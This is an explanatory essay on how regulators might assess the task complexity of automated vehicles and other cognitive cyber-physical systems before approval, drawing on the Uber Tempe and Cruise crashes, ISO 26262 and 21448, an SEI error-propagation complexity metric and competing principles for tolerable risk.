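# Assessing how hard cognitive cyber-physical systems are to specify and validate before approval

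## Cognitive cyber-physical systems and their approval

A cognitive cyber-physical system is a computer-controlled physical system that uses perception, reasoning, learning or adaptation to reach higher levels of automation. Automated cars are the usual example, but driverless trains, delivery drones, industrial robots and some medical devices also qualify. These systems take over decisions that a human driver or operator used to make, often in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. This makes them hard to approve, because an authority that lets one onto public roads has to judge its safety before most of the situations it will meet have occurred.

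In *Closing the gaps*, the safety engineers Simon Burton and John McDermid (2023) use the term systematic task complexity, or task complexity, for one part of this problem, the difficulty of completely modelling all the necessary aspects of a function and its operating scenarios. They propose that regulators could require an evaluation of task complexity as part of approval. Their proposal leaves out both systems that could change their own goals and "end-to-end" driving, in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. They consider machine learning only where it does a specific task in a well-defined context, so an assessor can still ask which part of the vehicle did what.

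### From sensing to action

Engineers often describe an automated vehicle's processing as a chain of four steps, which are sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while controlled by an experimental automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs in detail how the system moved through these steps.

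The car sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road at a place with no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of roughly 100 metres, but misinterpreted what it had detected. The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly, so it did not slow the car for her. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required a stronger response than Uber had specified for the braking system. Uber's design also ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe. It relied instead on the human operator in the driver's seat, who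 was looking down towards her phone. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Investigators found no defect in any major mechanical system that could have affected the car's performance. The NTSB attributed the crash to more than the software. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

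### Meeting the specification and being safe

A specification states what a system must do and under which conditions. Verification checks that the built system meets its specification. Validation assesses whether a system that meets its specification is good enough for its actual use. For driving functions, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the function will achieve its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. A criterion might be a maximum accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics, and the matching test might be a set number of hours on the road without hazardous behaviour.

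Uber's braking rule shows how a system can pass the first check and fail the second. The Tempe car would have passed a test of whether its software withheld emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable. Yet the NTSB concluded that this feature of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

A specification can also omit situations the system will face. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." A tester working from that design would have had no requirement about jaywalkers to test against. ISO calls such a gap an insufficiency of specification and gives the example of an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance lets the car drive too close to the one in front.

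### The operating domain and the open context

Developers can keep a specification manageable by restricting where the system may run. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which the developer designed the system. Uber's software drove the car only on designated routes that the company had mapped beforehand, and on the night of the crash the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop.

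Restricting a vehicle to a defined stretch of road does not determine what happens there. Beside the crash site was a wide median with a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs forbidding pedestrians to cross. Even this short, mapped loop therefore encouraged pedestrians to do something the design had not accounted for. The loop also changed after the crash, when the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

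Safety engineers call such an environment an open context, meaning that nobody can describe it fully in advance and that it changes over time. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Burton, who then directed vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, recommended starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening the domain as confidence grows. He warned that restrictions also add demands and risks. A car that may drive itself only in good light must keep measuring the light, and it must hand control back to the driver more often, which is itself risky.

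*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this difficulty would remain without machine learning, because the uncertainty of an open context affects any automated vehicle, however its developers build it. That seems right for the gap in Uber's design, since someone writing every rule by hand would still have had to think of people crossing mid-block. Learned components add problems of their own. Engineers cannot readily inspect how they work, and a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

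On this view, developers can reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after they have applied their safety measures, but they cannot eliminate it. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they usually do so in an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence and stated assumptions to support a claim about a system, such as that it is acceptably safe.

In an invented safety case for a campus shuttle, the top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on one two-kilometre route at up to 20 km/h. Narrower claims support it, such as that the shuttle detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and the developer backs these with detection tests and braking measurements. One stated assumption is that no parked vehicles line the route. If the campus later allows parking there, the braking measurements remain correct but the argument no longer holds, because someone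 can step out from behind a van.

### From component faults to insufficient functions

ISO 26262, the older of the two main safety standards for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. In *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, Burton (2022) divides these into random hardware errors, such as a chip that fails in service, and systematic errors in hardware or software. Classic analysis methods work well for both kinds. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a possible fault in a component and traces its consequences, while fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the faults that could produce it.

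Both methods need a fault to analyse, and ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is itself safe, so that danger comes from deviations from that function. This assumption is reasonable for an airbag controller but not for a car that has to recognise people, because the car can be free of every fault within the standard's scope and still misinterpret what is in front of it.

ISO 21448, published in a preliminary edition in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, fills that gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology cannot perform well enough. ISO presents it as a complement to ISO 26262, and a developer needs both. The standard is not intended for existing functions that have well-established and trusted methods for checking them, such as airbags and stability control. It therefore already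 begins to separate functions that engineers know how to check from those they do not. Work on a revision began in October 2025, according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards body.

An insufficiency can have no effect for years until the system meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in operation that reveals the insufficiency and can lead to a hazard. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification of objects, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign or its location caused the mistake.

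Developers can act on a triggering condition once they know of it. If low sun blinds a camera, they can add another kind of sensor or exclude low sun from the ODD. But Burton and McDermid hold that for complex systems, some triggering conditions will inevitably remain unknown at deployment. The hardest to foresee are combinations of several features of the surroundings with a particular state of the system. ISO 21448 calls for an argument that the remaining unknowns are sufficiently unlikely, but Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical threshold.

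"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, even if the situation is common. Every driver knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks. A condition can also remain a problem after developers know about it. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo announced a recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, published in The Straits Times, that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, later opened a review of the remedy because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished updating the software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

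In one of these incidents, on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, the car detected the bus. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), it stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Tests of the onboard software alone could not have exposed that weakness.

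### Three kinds of uncertainty

Burton and McDermid trace the difficulty of assuring such systems to uncertainty of three kinds, and a single crash illustrates two of them.

Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether developers have defined safe behaviour, acceptable risk and the operating domain correctly and completely. One example is what a car should do in the first second after hitting someone. A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, stopped, and about 0.05 seconds later began to pull out of the traffic lane, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over in such cases. The stated aim was to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a state that reduces risk when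 a trip cannot continue. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) objects that such a condition is at best relative, and that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it.

Technical uncertainty is unpredictability in how the system's sensors, software and other components perform. In the Cruise crash, the car wrongly diagnosed a side impact when it had run over the pedestrian from the front. Part of her legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise a trapped person in the image. A better rule for the moment after a collision would therefore have helped only if the perception software could supply the fact the rule depended on.

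Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the argument that the system is safe is complete and valid. For example, a developer might report that its camera software found 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set. Even if the figure is accurate, an assessor can doubt whether the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive, or whether the misses cluster in a particular group, such as people pushing bicycles at night. Burton and Herd (2023) describe a significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument at all for complex learned functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. Because this doubt is about the argument, a car may be safe even though nobody can yet show it.

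### The approval decision

An approval decision is an authority's decision to let a system, or a type of system, operate under stated conditions. Before that, the manufacturer must judge the product ready for release. Who decides next depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the vehicle is a test car or a finished product. In the European Union, for example, fully automated vehicles go through type approval. Burton and McDermid discuss a British proposal under which the manufacturer would submit a safety case (an assurance case about safety) to the responsible authority before initial deployment, and a regulator would then monitor how the vehicles perform in use.

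No authority had made a comparable judgement in Tempe. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for testing automated vehicles, and the NTSB recommended that the state create one. Under this process, developers would submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and a group of experts would evaluate it before the state granted a permit.

If those experts had reviewed an application from Uber at the start of 2018, they could have objected to the braking rule and asked what would happen when the operator looked away. The missing provision for jaywalkers would have been much harder to spot, because nothing in a document shows what its writers never considered. To notice it, the experts would have needed their own knowledge of the streets of Tempe and some reason to think it more complete than Uber's. Every approval decision of this kind therefore depends on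 how much anyone can know beforehand about the system and its surroundings, which test results alone cannot establish.

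## What complexity means in this assessment

Automated tasks differ in how much anyone can know about them beforehand. Burton and McDermid introduced task complexity to capture that difference. They define it as the difficulty of completely modelling all the necessary aspects of a function and its operating scenarios. A model here can be any description that engineers reason from, such as a list of requirements, a catalogue of traffic situations or a simulation. Only the necessary aspects have to be modelled. For example, the developer of a campus shuttle has to model its braking distance on wet asphalt but can ignore the colour of the buildings, unless the camera might mistake a pale wall for the sky.

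Burton and McDermid also interpret task complexity as a measure of the specification, technical and assurance uncertainty expected to remain in the system.

### Modelling difficulty and residual uncertainty

These two quantities usually rise together, but either can be high while the other is low. If developers cannot describe what may appear in front of a car, they cannot specify a response to all of it, and an assessor cannot tell whether the tests covered enough. Burton and McDermid treat the two quantities as one when they compare a function that reads speed-limit signs with one that recognises pedestrians in a city, and they expect less uncertainty of every kind in the sign-reading function.

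A task can be hard to model and still involve little uncertainty. When a train brakes in autumn on rails coated with crushed leaves, the grip of its wheels depends on the leaves, the moisture, the weight of the train and much else, so a complete model would be very hard to build. But an operator that had run the same trains on the same line for forty years, and recorded where each one stopped, could set a safe braking distance from those records without understanding the grip.

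The records help because they turn ignorance into what Burton and McDermid call statistical uncertainty, which can be expressed as a probability. They help less against ontological uncertainty, where a model leaves out something relevant and its users do not know it. If the operator buys lighter trains, the old stopping distances may no longer apply, and correcting them would require a model of the grip or years of new records. Long observation lowers uncertainty while the system and its surroundings stay the same, but the modelling difficulty returns when either changes. Automated cars benefit much less from long observation, because their software keeps changing and accident records from public roads mostly describe human drivers' mistakes.

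In the opposite case, a warehouse needs to know whether a loading door is shut. A magnetic switch on the frame can detect this, and an engineer could describe the whole task on one page. Another developer might use a camera and a neural network trained on a few hundred photographs. The task is no harder to model, but the assessor now has to consider how the network responds to glare or a dirty lens.

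Modelling difficulty is a property of a function and its setting, while residual uncertainty also depends on the design and the evidence someone has collected. A regulator could therefore rate modelling difficulty once for all shuttles on a certain class of road, but would have to estimate residual uncertainty afresh for each applicant. Burton and McDermid write of the *expected* level of uncertainty, which may mean a forecast that assumes a competent developer and no particular design. Under that assumption, the warehouse door causes no trouble, since a competent developer would fit the switch, but the train still does. An assessor who gives a single rating should therefore state which of the two quantities it expresses.

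### The five dimensions

Burton and McDermid name five dimensions that a deployment decision should consider:

- Confidence in the specification: how confidently anyone can define safe behaviour and tolerable residual risk for the system.
- Inherent technical uncertainty: how unpredictable the performance of the system's technology is.
- Ability to understand behaviour: whether people can make sense of what the system does, especially in critical situations and when they investigate an incident.
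- Adequacy of assessment methods: whether suitable methods exist for assessing the system's capabilities and the uncertainty that remains.
- Ability to monitor: whether someone can observe the system in operation and predict a rise in risk from leading indicators, which are observations that signal rising risk before harm occurs.

Most of this list concerns residual uncertainty. Confidence in the specification directly relates to how completely one can model a task, but the other dimensions depend at least as much on the chosen technology and on the tools and skills of the people who examine it. A new test method could therefore improve a function's rating even if the streets stayed the same.

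A task can also be easy on one dimension and hard on another. The rule that a car must not pass a stopped school bus with flashing red lights is among the clearest traffic rules, but Waymo's cars still broke it. An assessor who looked only at the specification would have rated that part of the task as easy.

Burton and McDermid provide no scale for any of the dimensions and no rule for combining them, and they leave definitive criteria to future research. Five scores could not simply be added up, because a high value is desirable for confidence or monitoring but undesirable for technical uncertainty. A sum would also assume that strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another, which is only sometimes true. Good monitoring can uncover situations that the specification left out, but it does little good if nobody understands the system well enough to interpret an alarm. An average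 could hide this combination of good monitoring and poor understanding, so five separate ratings would be safer.

### Purpose, context and realisation

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), four engineers at Bosch, argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that no amount of effort can make the model of a street complete. They describe any engineering solution by its purpose, its context and its realisation, and draw these as the corners of a "validation triangle". The purpose might be automated driving on a highway, the context German highways in daytime, and the realisation a particular car with its sensors and software.

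The argument starts from the claim that nobody can describe one corner without assuming something about the other two. Metal structures beside the road matter if the car uses radar, and heat radiation matters only if it can affect one of the car's sensors. An engineer listing the relevant features of a highway therefore has to know what will drive on it and for what purpose.

They then argue that none of the corners can be stated completely. An open context contains infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, and new ones appear after the product's release. This premise matters mainly because the corners depend on one another. A developer can safely ignore infinitely many details that make no difference, but which details do make a difference depends on the purpose and the machine, so the developer can't identify them by studying the highway alone.

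For the purpose, Poddey and colleagues distinguish what people want from what they have written down. Most people can say how a car should behave in a situation described to them. They cannot go through every situation in advance, so they write abstract requirements, such as keeping a safe distance, and leave the rest to interpretation. Burton and McDermid call the resulting difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap.

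The realisation of a complex system is hard to describe completely because the system's behaviour results from how its components interact. A car may behave differently from how its developers expect, and Poddey and colleagues hold that this would be true even without an open context.

If Poddey and colleagues are right on these points, developers reason only about models of the purpose, context and realisation, never about the real ones. Each model rests on assumptions, some of which developers make unknowingly. Where an assumption fails, the model differs from the world, which Poddey and colleagues call a deductive gap, and a car can pass every check against its specification and still be unsafe. Testing may not help, because testers usually derive their tests from the same model. If a team tested only with pedestrians at crosswalks, good results would strengthen its confidence in a design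 that did not account for jaywalkers. Poddey and colleagues call such a result a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence.

They also put the developer's goal into symbols. Let T stand for purpose, context and realisation together. T̄ is the developers' model, T† is what holds in reality, and T̃ is the set of perfectly valid solutions, those that carry no risk at all. Development succeeds if

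T̄ ≈ T† and T† ∈ {T̃ + loss}

The model must be close enough to reality, and the real system must be either perfectly valid or capable of causing only acceptable losses. Both conditions must continue to hold under stress, but developers have direct access only to T̄. If the system is unsafe, tests based on their model can reveal the danger only if the model is accurate. If the model is wrong, the system may still be safe by chance, but a shift in what society accepts could then make it unacceptable without the developers noticing.

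If an omniscient observer could draw the boundary of T̃, validation would reduce to verification, because it would only require checking a system against a finished description. Poddey and colleagues conclude that without such an observer, a complex system in an open context will never be perfectly valid.

In this argument, the open context is only one source of difficulty. Unwritten wishes and surprising interactions between components also occur in factories. An open context such as a street adds another source of omissions, which the developer can neither remove nor bound.

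### Degrees of incompleteness

If nobody can describe an open context completely, measuring how hard it is to do so seems useless. Every task on a public road would be rated "impossible", and an authority would learn nothing from the rating.

Poddey and colleagues write that no model is complete and correct in every respect, but that a model can be sufficiently complete and correct for a certain purpose in a given context. They therefore want developers to aim for a valid system, meaning one without unreasonable risk, rather than a perfectly valid one. Burton and McDermid's word "necessary" can be read the same way. On this reading, task complexity is how hard it is to reach a sufficient model, which can vary greatly between tasks even if a complete model is impossible for all of them.

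Automatic windscreen wipers and robotaxis work in the same open context, where anything that can happen on a street can happen in front of them. Their different purposes determine how much their developers can leave out of the model. The wipers only have to detect water on the glass, and the driver can use the switch if they get it wrong, so nearly everything their developers leave out is harmless. A robotaxi's developers can leave out far less, because almost anything on the street may require the car to respond.

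In *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, Burton and Herd (2023) also propose treating complexity as a matter of degree, with one continuum for the task and environment, one for the training and test data, and one for the machine-learning model. They ask whether this would help to judge what level of safety a particular learned function can achieve.

The objection still partly holds. To judge how far a model is from sufficient, an assessor needs some idea of what it is missing, but cannot directly observe what nobody has thought of. Two tasks could therefore receive the same rating even though one involves many more unforeseen situations. What counts as sufficient also depends on how much risk society tolerates, which Poddey and colleagues describe as a moving target, so a rating can go out of date even if the car and the street stay the same.

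A developer also cannot lower the difficulty simply by writing more. Poddey and colleagues separate implicit complexity, which lies in everything a description leaves open, from explicit complexity, which lies in the description itself. When engineers replace a vague goal with detailed rules, they leave less open, but they may misunderstand the intricate set of rules that results. Separate rules for every arrangement of parked cars would leave little to interpretation, but nobody could keep them all in mind. Poddey and colleagues therefore look for an optimum between the two kinds of complexity, and an assessor can infer little from a specification's length about whether it is complete enough.

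### Emergent behaviour

Engineers also use the word complexity for properties of the system itself. *Complexity (glossary)*, an entry in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), includes two definitions that don't mention the task. One is based on how hard it is to predict what a system will do and what would happen if it were changed. The other describes designs or code that are hard to understand because they have many parts or many connections between parts.

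The difficulty of predicting behaviour is closely related to emergence. Burton and McDermid define a complex system as one whose behaviours emerge from the interactions between its parts, and that nobody would predict from knowing only the parts and their interactions. For example, each car in a line follows the one ahead by the same sensible rule. The first driver brakes lightly, the second brakes a little harder, and so on, until traffic further back stops even though no car has a fault and nothing blocks the road.

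Strictly, this example does not meet Burton and McDermid's definition, because an engineer who knows the car-following rule can simulate the line of cars and predict the jam. Taken literally, their definition covers only behaviour that remains unpredictable even to someone who knows every part and every interaction, and few engineered products may fit that. Poddey and colleagues make the weaker claim that it is hard to give a formally complete account of behaviour that arises from a complex interplay. This claim is enough for an approval decision, because behaviour that nobody predicted is just as dangerous even if someone could have predicted it.

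Emergence matters to safety assessors because safety is itself emergent. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, by the assurance company DNV, argues that safety is not a property of individual components and that assessors cannot determine it from the components' reliability. A car with good brakes and a good camera is still unsafe if the software between them reacts too late.

According to Burton and McDermid, the complexity of the task, together with that of the system and its environment, leads to emergent behaviour. But a complex task and emergent behaviour can each occur without much of the other. The cars in the line have the simple task of keeping their distance, and they still produce the jam. A single camera that must decide whether a child at the kerb is about to run into the road has a task that nobody can fully describe, even if its electronics behave predictably.

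### Counting the ways an error can spread

Structural complexity is the number of parts in a system and the connections between them, which makes it easier to count than task complexity. In 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for a way to measure the complexity of avionics, the electronic systems of aircraft, and for a threshold above which a system would be too complex for anyone to assure its safety. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University took on the project.

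Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017), in *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*, report that the SEI team first considered the size of a system, for example in lines of code, but could not establish a clear link to safety. After reviewing 35 candidate metrics, the team decided to measure the safety case instead of the aircraft. Whenever an error in one component can pass to another, someone has to argue that nothing dangerous follows, and a reviewer has to check the argument. The team therefore counted the ways in which errors can pass between components and called the result error-propagation complexity (EPC):

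EPC = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ F(i, j, k) × R(i, j, k)

The index i runs over the system's modes, such as take-off and landing, and j runs over the components active in each mode. The index k runs over a component's propagation points, which are the outputs or other interfaces through which an error can leave the component. F is the number of different failures that can leave through a given point, and R, the fan-out, is the number of other components they can reach from there.

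Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance*, work through a small example, a stepper motor that helps control an aircraft engine. The design has one mode and four components (a controller, a data bus, an actuator and the motor), and they count the environment as a fifth. Each has one propagation point and a fan-out of one, so only the number of failures varies. The environment can pass three failures into the system, the controller four to the bus, the bus three to the actuator, the actuator three to the motor, and the motor three back to the environment, for a total of 16.

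A wheel-brake design with 20 components takes more work. In each row below, the score is the product of the four numbers before it. Ten components with identical values share a row.

| Component | Number | Propagation points each | Failures per point | Fan-out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors, pedals, skid units, pumps, accumulator and shutoff | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Processor partitions | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
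| Command units, output to three components | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Command units, output to one component | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Processor and memory | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Selector | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Select unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | | | | **34** |

The two command units contribute eight of the 34 points, mostly because each has one output that goes to three other components. A designer could use the table to find such outputs early, and the SEI team suggests that manufacturers compare alternative designs in this way.

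Sheard and colleagues tried the formula on two versions of the stepper motor, which scored 17 and 16, and two of the wheel brake, which scored between 30 and 34. Different people who applied it to these designs got similar results. A larger, hypothetical aircraft design with 28 components scored about 203. Much of that increase may reflect real connections, but some may come from how the designs were recorded. Sheard and colleagues suspect that the wheel-brake model was incomplete, since it lists only one or two failures for most components, and they warn that classifying errors coarsely lowers the score. Coarse classification also leaves longer arguments to review.

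### From a count to a threshold

To turn the score into a limit, the team estimated how long reviewers need per point. For the fast estimate, one team member read the safety cases of both stepper motors twice, averaging 0.51 minutes per point. The slow estimate of 1.31 minutes per point is based on a typical code inspection speed of four pages an hour.

The team then invented an avionics system of 140 subsystems with a total score of 5,110. It assumed that four reviewers, working three hours a day, would examine each subsystem 60 times, for 30 hazards in two modes each. The reviews would take between 12.2 and 39.9 staff-years, or roughly 2.4 to 7.8 staff-years per thousand points. To estimate the available effort, the team started with the 200,000 hours that FAA staff reportedly spent on the Boeing 787 over eight years and assumed that half of them, or 50 staff-years, went to avionics. Dividing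 50 by the two rates gives thresholds of about 6,400 and 21,000 points. Sheard and colleagues tentatively recommend treating avionics below the lower threshold as assurable, those above the higher one as "too complex to assure safety", and those in between as borderline.

The limit depends as much on the reviewers as on the aircraft. With twice the staff, the same calculation would permit twice the complexity. Sheard and colleagues ask readers to treat the limit with great caution, since many of the numbers behind it are speculative. An earlier calculation, in an appendix to their report, gave a limit of 2,500 to 20,000. The report is not FAA policy.

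The threshold has a more basic weakness. It is based on the assumption that effort grows in proportion to the score, which does not hold for the two stepper motor designs behind the fast estimate. The redesign uses a hypothetical hardware part that rules out one troublesome failure. This lowers the score by only 6 per cent, from 17 to 16, but Sheard and colleagues state that the original takes 100 to 200 per cent more effort to review. In the original, the possibility of that failure imposed extra requirements on the components in between, and each requirement needed its own argument. The safety case for the original ran to 1,169 words, against 468 for the redesign.

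The formula also omits the complexity inside each component, hazards that emerge when properly functioning components interact, and cyberattacks. It makes no allowance for familiar parts, although a module with years of safe service presumably needs less review than a new one. The SEI team put the question of familiar parts at the top of its list for future research.

At least one attempt to link system complexity to safety came before the SEI team's formula, which the team described as the first such link it knew of. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Computer Systems*, set out to make Normal Accident Theory measurable for computer systems. According to that theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are highly interconnected and tightly coupled. Sammarco applied it to a system's requirements, which exist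 before there is a design whose parts can be counted.

### A factory cell and a pavement robot

Structural complexity and task complexity can rank systems in opposite orders, as two invented systems show. The first is a large factory cell with 60 robots, conveyors and controllers behind a fence. Each component has two propagation points, and three failures can leave through each point and reach five other components. This gives a score of 60 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 1,800 in one mode and 7,200 in four. For scale, an aircraft system with this score would already be borderline under the SEI thresholds, which apply to avionics with a particular review budget.

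The other example is a single function that a delivery robot on a public pavement uses to decide whether a person in its path is about to step aside. A camera, a processor and a brake controller form a chain, and each can pass three failures to one other component, so the score is nine.

The order is reversed for task complexity. The cell's engineers chose its surroundings so that they could describe them. They know the shape of each workpiece, the lighting stays constant, and the robots stop if anyone opens the gate. Burton and McDermid note that "fully autonomous" systems already exist in rail and factories, where environments are relatively controlled. The pavement robot may meet someone who has not seen it or cannot see it, a child who wants to play with it, or two people who each expect the other to move. Its developers can keep adding to this list, but they can never know that it is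 complete.

The count of nine leaves out the environment, which is arguably the most important component. Sheard and colleagues advise treating the environment as part of the system, as they did for the stepper motor, but they admit that its propagation points become hard to define once a system interacts directly with people or the atmosphere. For the pavement robot, an analyst would have to enter the number of ways passers-by can mislead it. With ten, the total rises to 19, and with ten thousand it exceeds that of the factory cell. Any figure would be a guess about what an assessment of task complexity is supposed to judge, so the formula cannot replace that assessment.

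The factory cell still needs careful review. Its robots might, for example, end up waiting for one another in a way nobody foresaw, and checking 7,200 possible propagations takes a long time. An authority that lacked this time could hire more reviewers, but they would not complete the list of people on the pavement. The authority would have to limit where the pavement robot may go, or ask for evidence from its operation there.

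## Confidence in the specification

Confidence in the specification, the first of Burton and McDermid's five dimensions, depends on the scenarios, the rules of safe behaviour and the level of tolerable risk. A pavement robot's specification can omit some of the people the robot might meet, rules such as how closely it may pass someone who is standing still, or a level of risk that the public will tolerate. Developers also need a sufficiently complete model of the scenarios to judge whether their training and test data are complete.

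A developer can have one of these and lack another. The operator of baggage tractors on a closed airport apron may know almost every situation the tractors will meet, and the airport's manual may specify who gives way, yet nobody may have agreed how many injuries a year would be too many. Robotaxis are closer to the opposite case. Burton and McDermid note that the European Union has mentioned targets such as 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one in ten million hours, but a developer cannot work out from such a number what a car should do when it meets a funeral procession.

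The gaps also affect one another. A developer estimates total risk by adding up the risks of the listed scenarios, so the estimate will be too low if the list omits a dangerous one.

### The semantic gap

The semantic gap between intended and specified functionality arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions for a system are more varied than the explicit, concrete specification. Burton and McDermid give three causes:

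- The environment is complex and unpredictable.
- The system is complex and unpredictable too, as are its interactions with other machines and with people.
- Decisions pass from a person to a system that lacks the person's understanding of what the decision involves.

Suppose a developer writes the rule "do not cross a solid line", and a van stops to unload in the only lane of a road with a solid line down the middle. A human driver would wait a moment, look ahead and go round it. The automated car follows its specification and stays behind the van for half an hour, which nobody wanted.

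The developer therefore adds an exception that the car may cross the line to pass a stationary obstruction if the oncoming lane is clear. British traffic rules contain a similar exception for stationary vehicles, and human drivers manage with it. But the car's software needs a way to identify a stationary obstruction. For the first few seconds, a bus at a stop, the last car in a queue at a red light and a car whose driver has stopped to let a child cross all look much like the parked van, and passing the last of these could kill the child.

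"Clear" is no easier to define. If the car passes the van at 20 km/h and travels 30 metres in the oncoming lane, it spends about 5.4 seconds there. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 metres in that time, so the automated car needs at least 105 metres of empty road before it pulls out. If the oncoming car is travelling at 70 km/h, it needs 135 metres. The developer has to decide which speed to assume, and if they choose the worst case, the car may never get past the van. Road authorities also tend to paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far ahead, so the exception tends to apply where it is most dangerous.

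Each of the three causes contributes here. Streets have more kinds of obstruction than anyone will list. The automated car's hesitation makes the driver behind more likely to lose patience and pull out at the same moment as the car. When a person was driving, nobody had to write down what "clear" meant, because the driver judged it on the spot.

Even a single word can leave a gap between a specification and the data a system receives. The instruction "brake for pedestrians" relies on a concept that is not in the camera's output, which is a grid of pixel values. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of those pixels, a concept on a different level of meaning from the data. Developers usually bridge this gap with examples that people have labelled. Someone then has to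 decide whether the label covers a man in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or a road worker half inside a manhole, and a labeller may make that decision without noticing it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements are scattered across regulations, safety cases, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations. It proposes using foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) to draft candidate requirements from such material, then using formal consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review to establish which are valid.

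This could save a lot of clerical work, and a model trained on enough human writing might well generate the case of the stopped car with a child in front of it. But a consistency check only finds rules that contradict each other, so it would have missed the problem with the original rule about the solid line, which contradicted no other rule.

### How much risk is tolerable

No experiment can settle how much risk is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 bases the answer on "valid societal or moral concepts". Engineers have tried to turn such concepts into tests, and four of these tests come up often.

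*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a principle of British safety law, requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB) requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. *Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM), from German railway practice, starts from the natural death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die. Railway engineers traditionally put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and allow a new technical system to add no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year per person.

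*Positive risk balance* compares an automated vehicle with human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a German government ethics commission. In 2017, the commission considered it unjustifiable to license automated systems unless they promise at least to reduce harm compared with human driving.

These principles can lead to different conclusions about the same vehicle. Suppose an automated shuttle will replace a town's minibus, and that 20,000 people ride it or live along its route. The developer expects 0.03 deaths a year, or about one every 33 years. The minibus caused 0.02 a year, and the figure would have been 0.05 if its passengers had driven their own cars. An additional sensor would cost €20,000, last ten years and prevent 0.01 deaths a year.

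| Principle | What the assessor compares | Result for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | €200,000 per death prevented by the sensor, against the few million euros that governments often consider worth spending | Fails until the developer adds the sensor |
| GAMAB | 0.03 deaths a year against 0.02 for the minibus | Fails |
| MEM | 1.5 in a million per person per year, on average, against a limit of 10 in a million | Passes |
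| Positive risk balance, ordinary drivers | 0.03 against 0.05 | Passes |
| Positive risk balance, minibus drivers | 0.03 against 0.02 | Fails |

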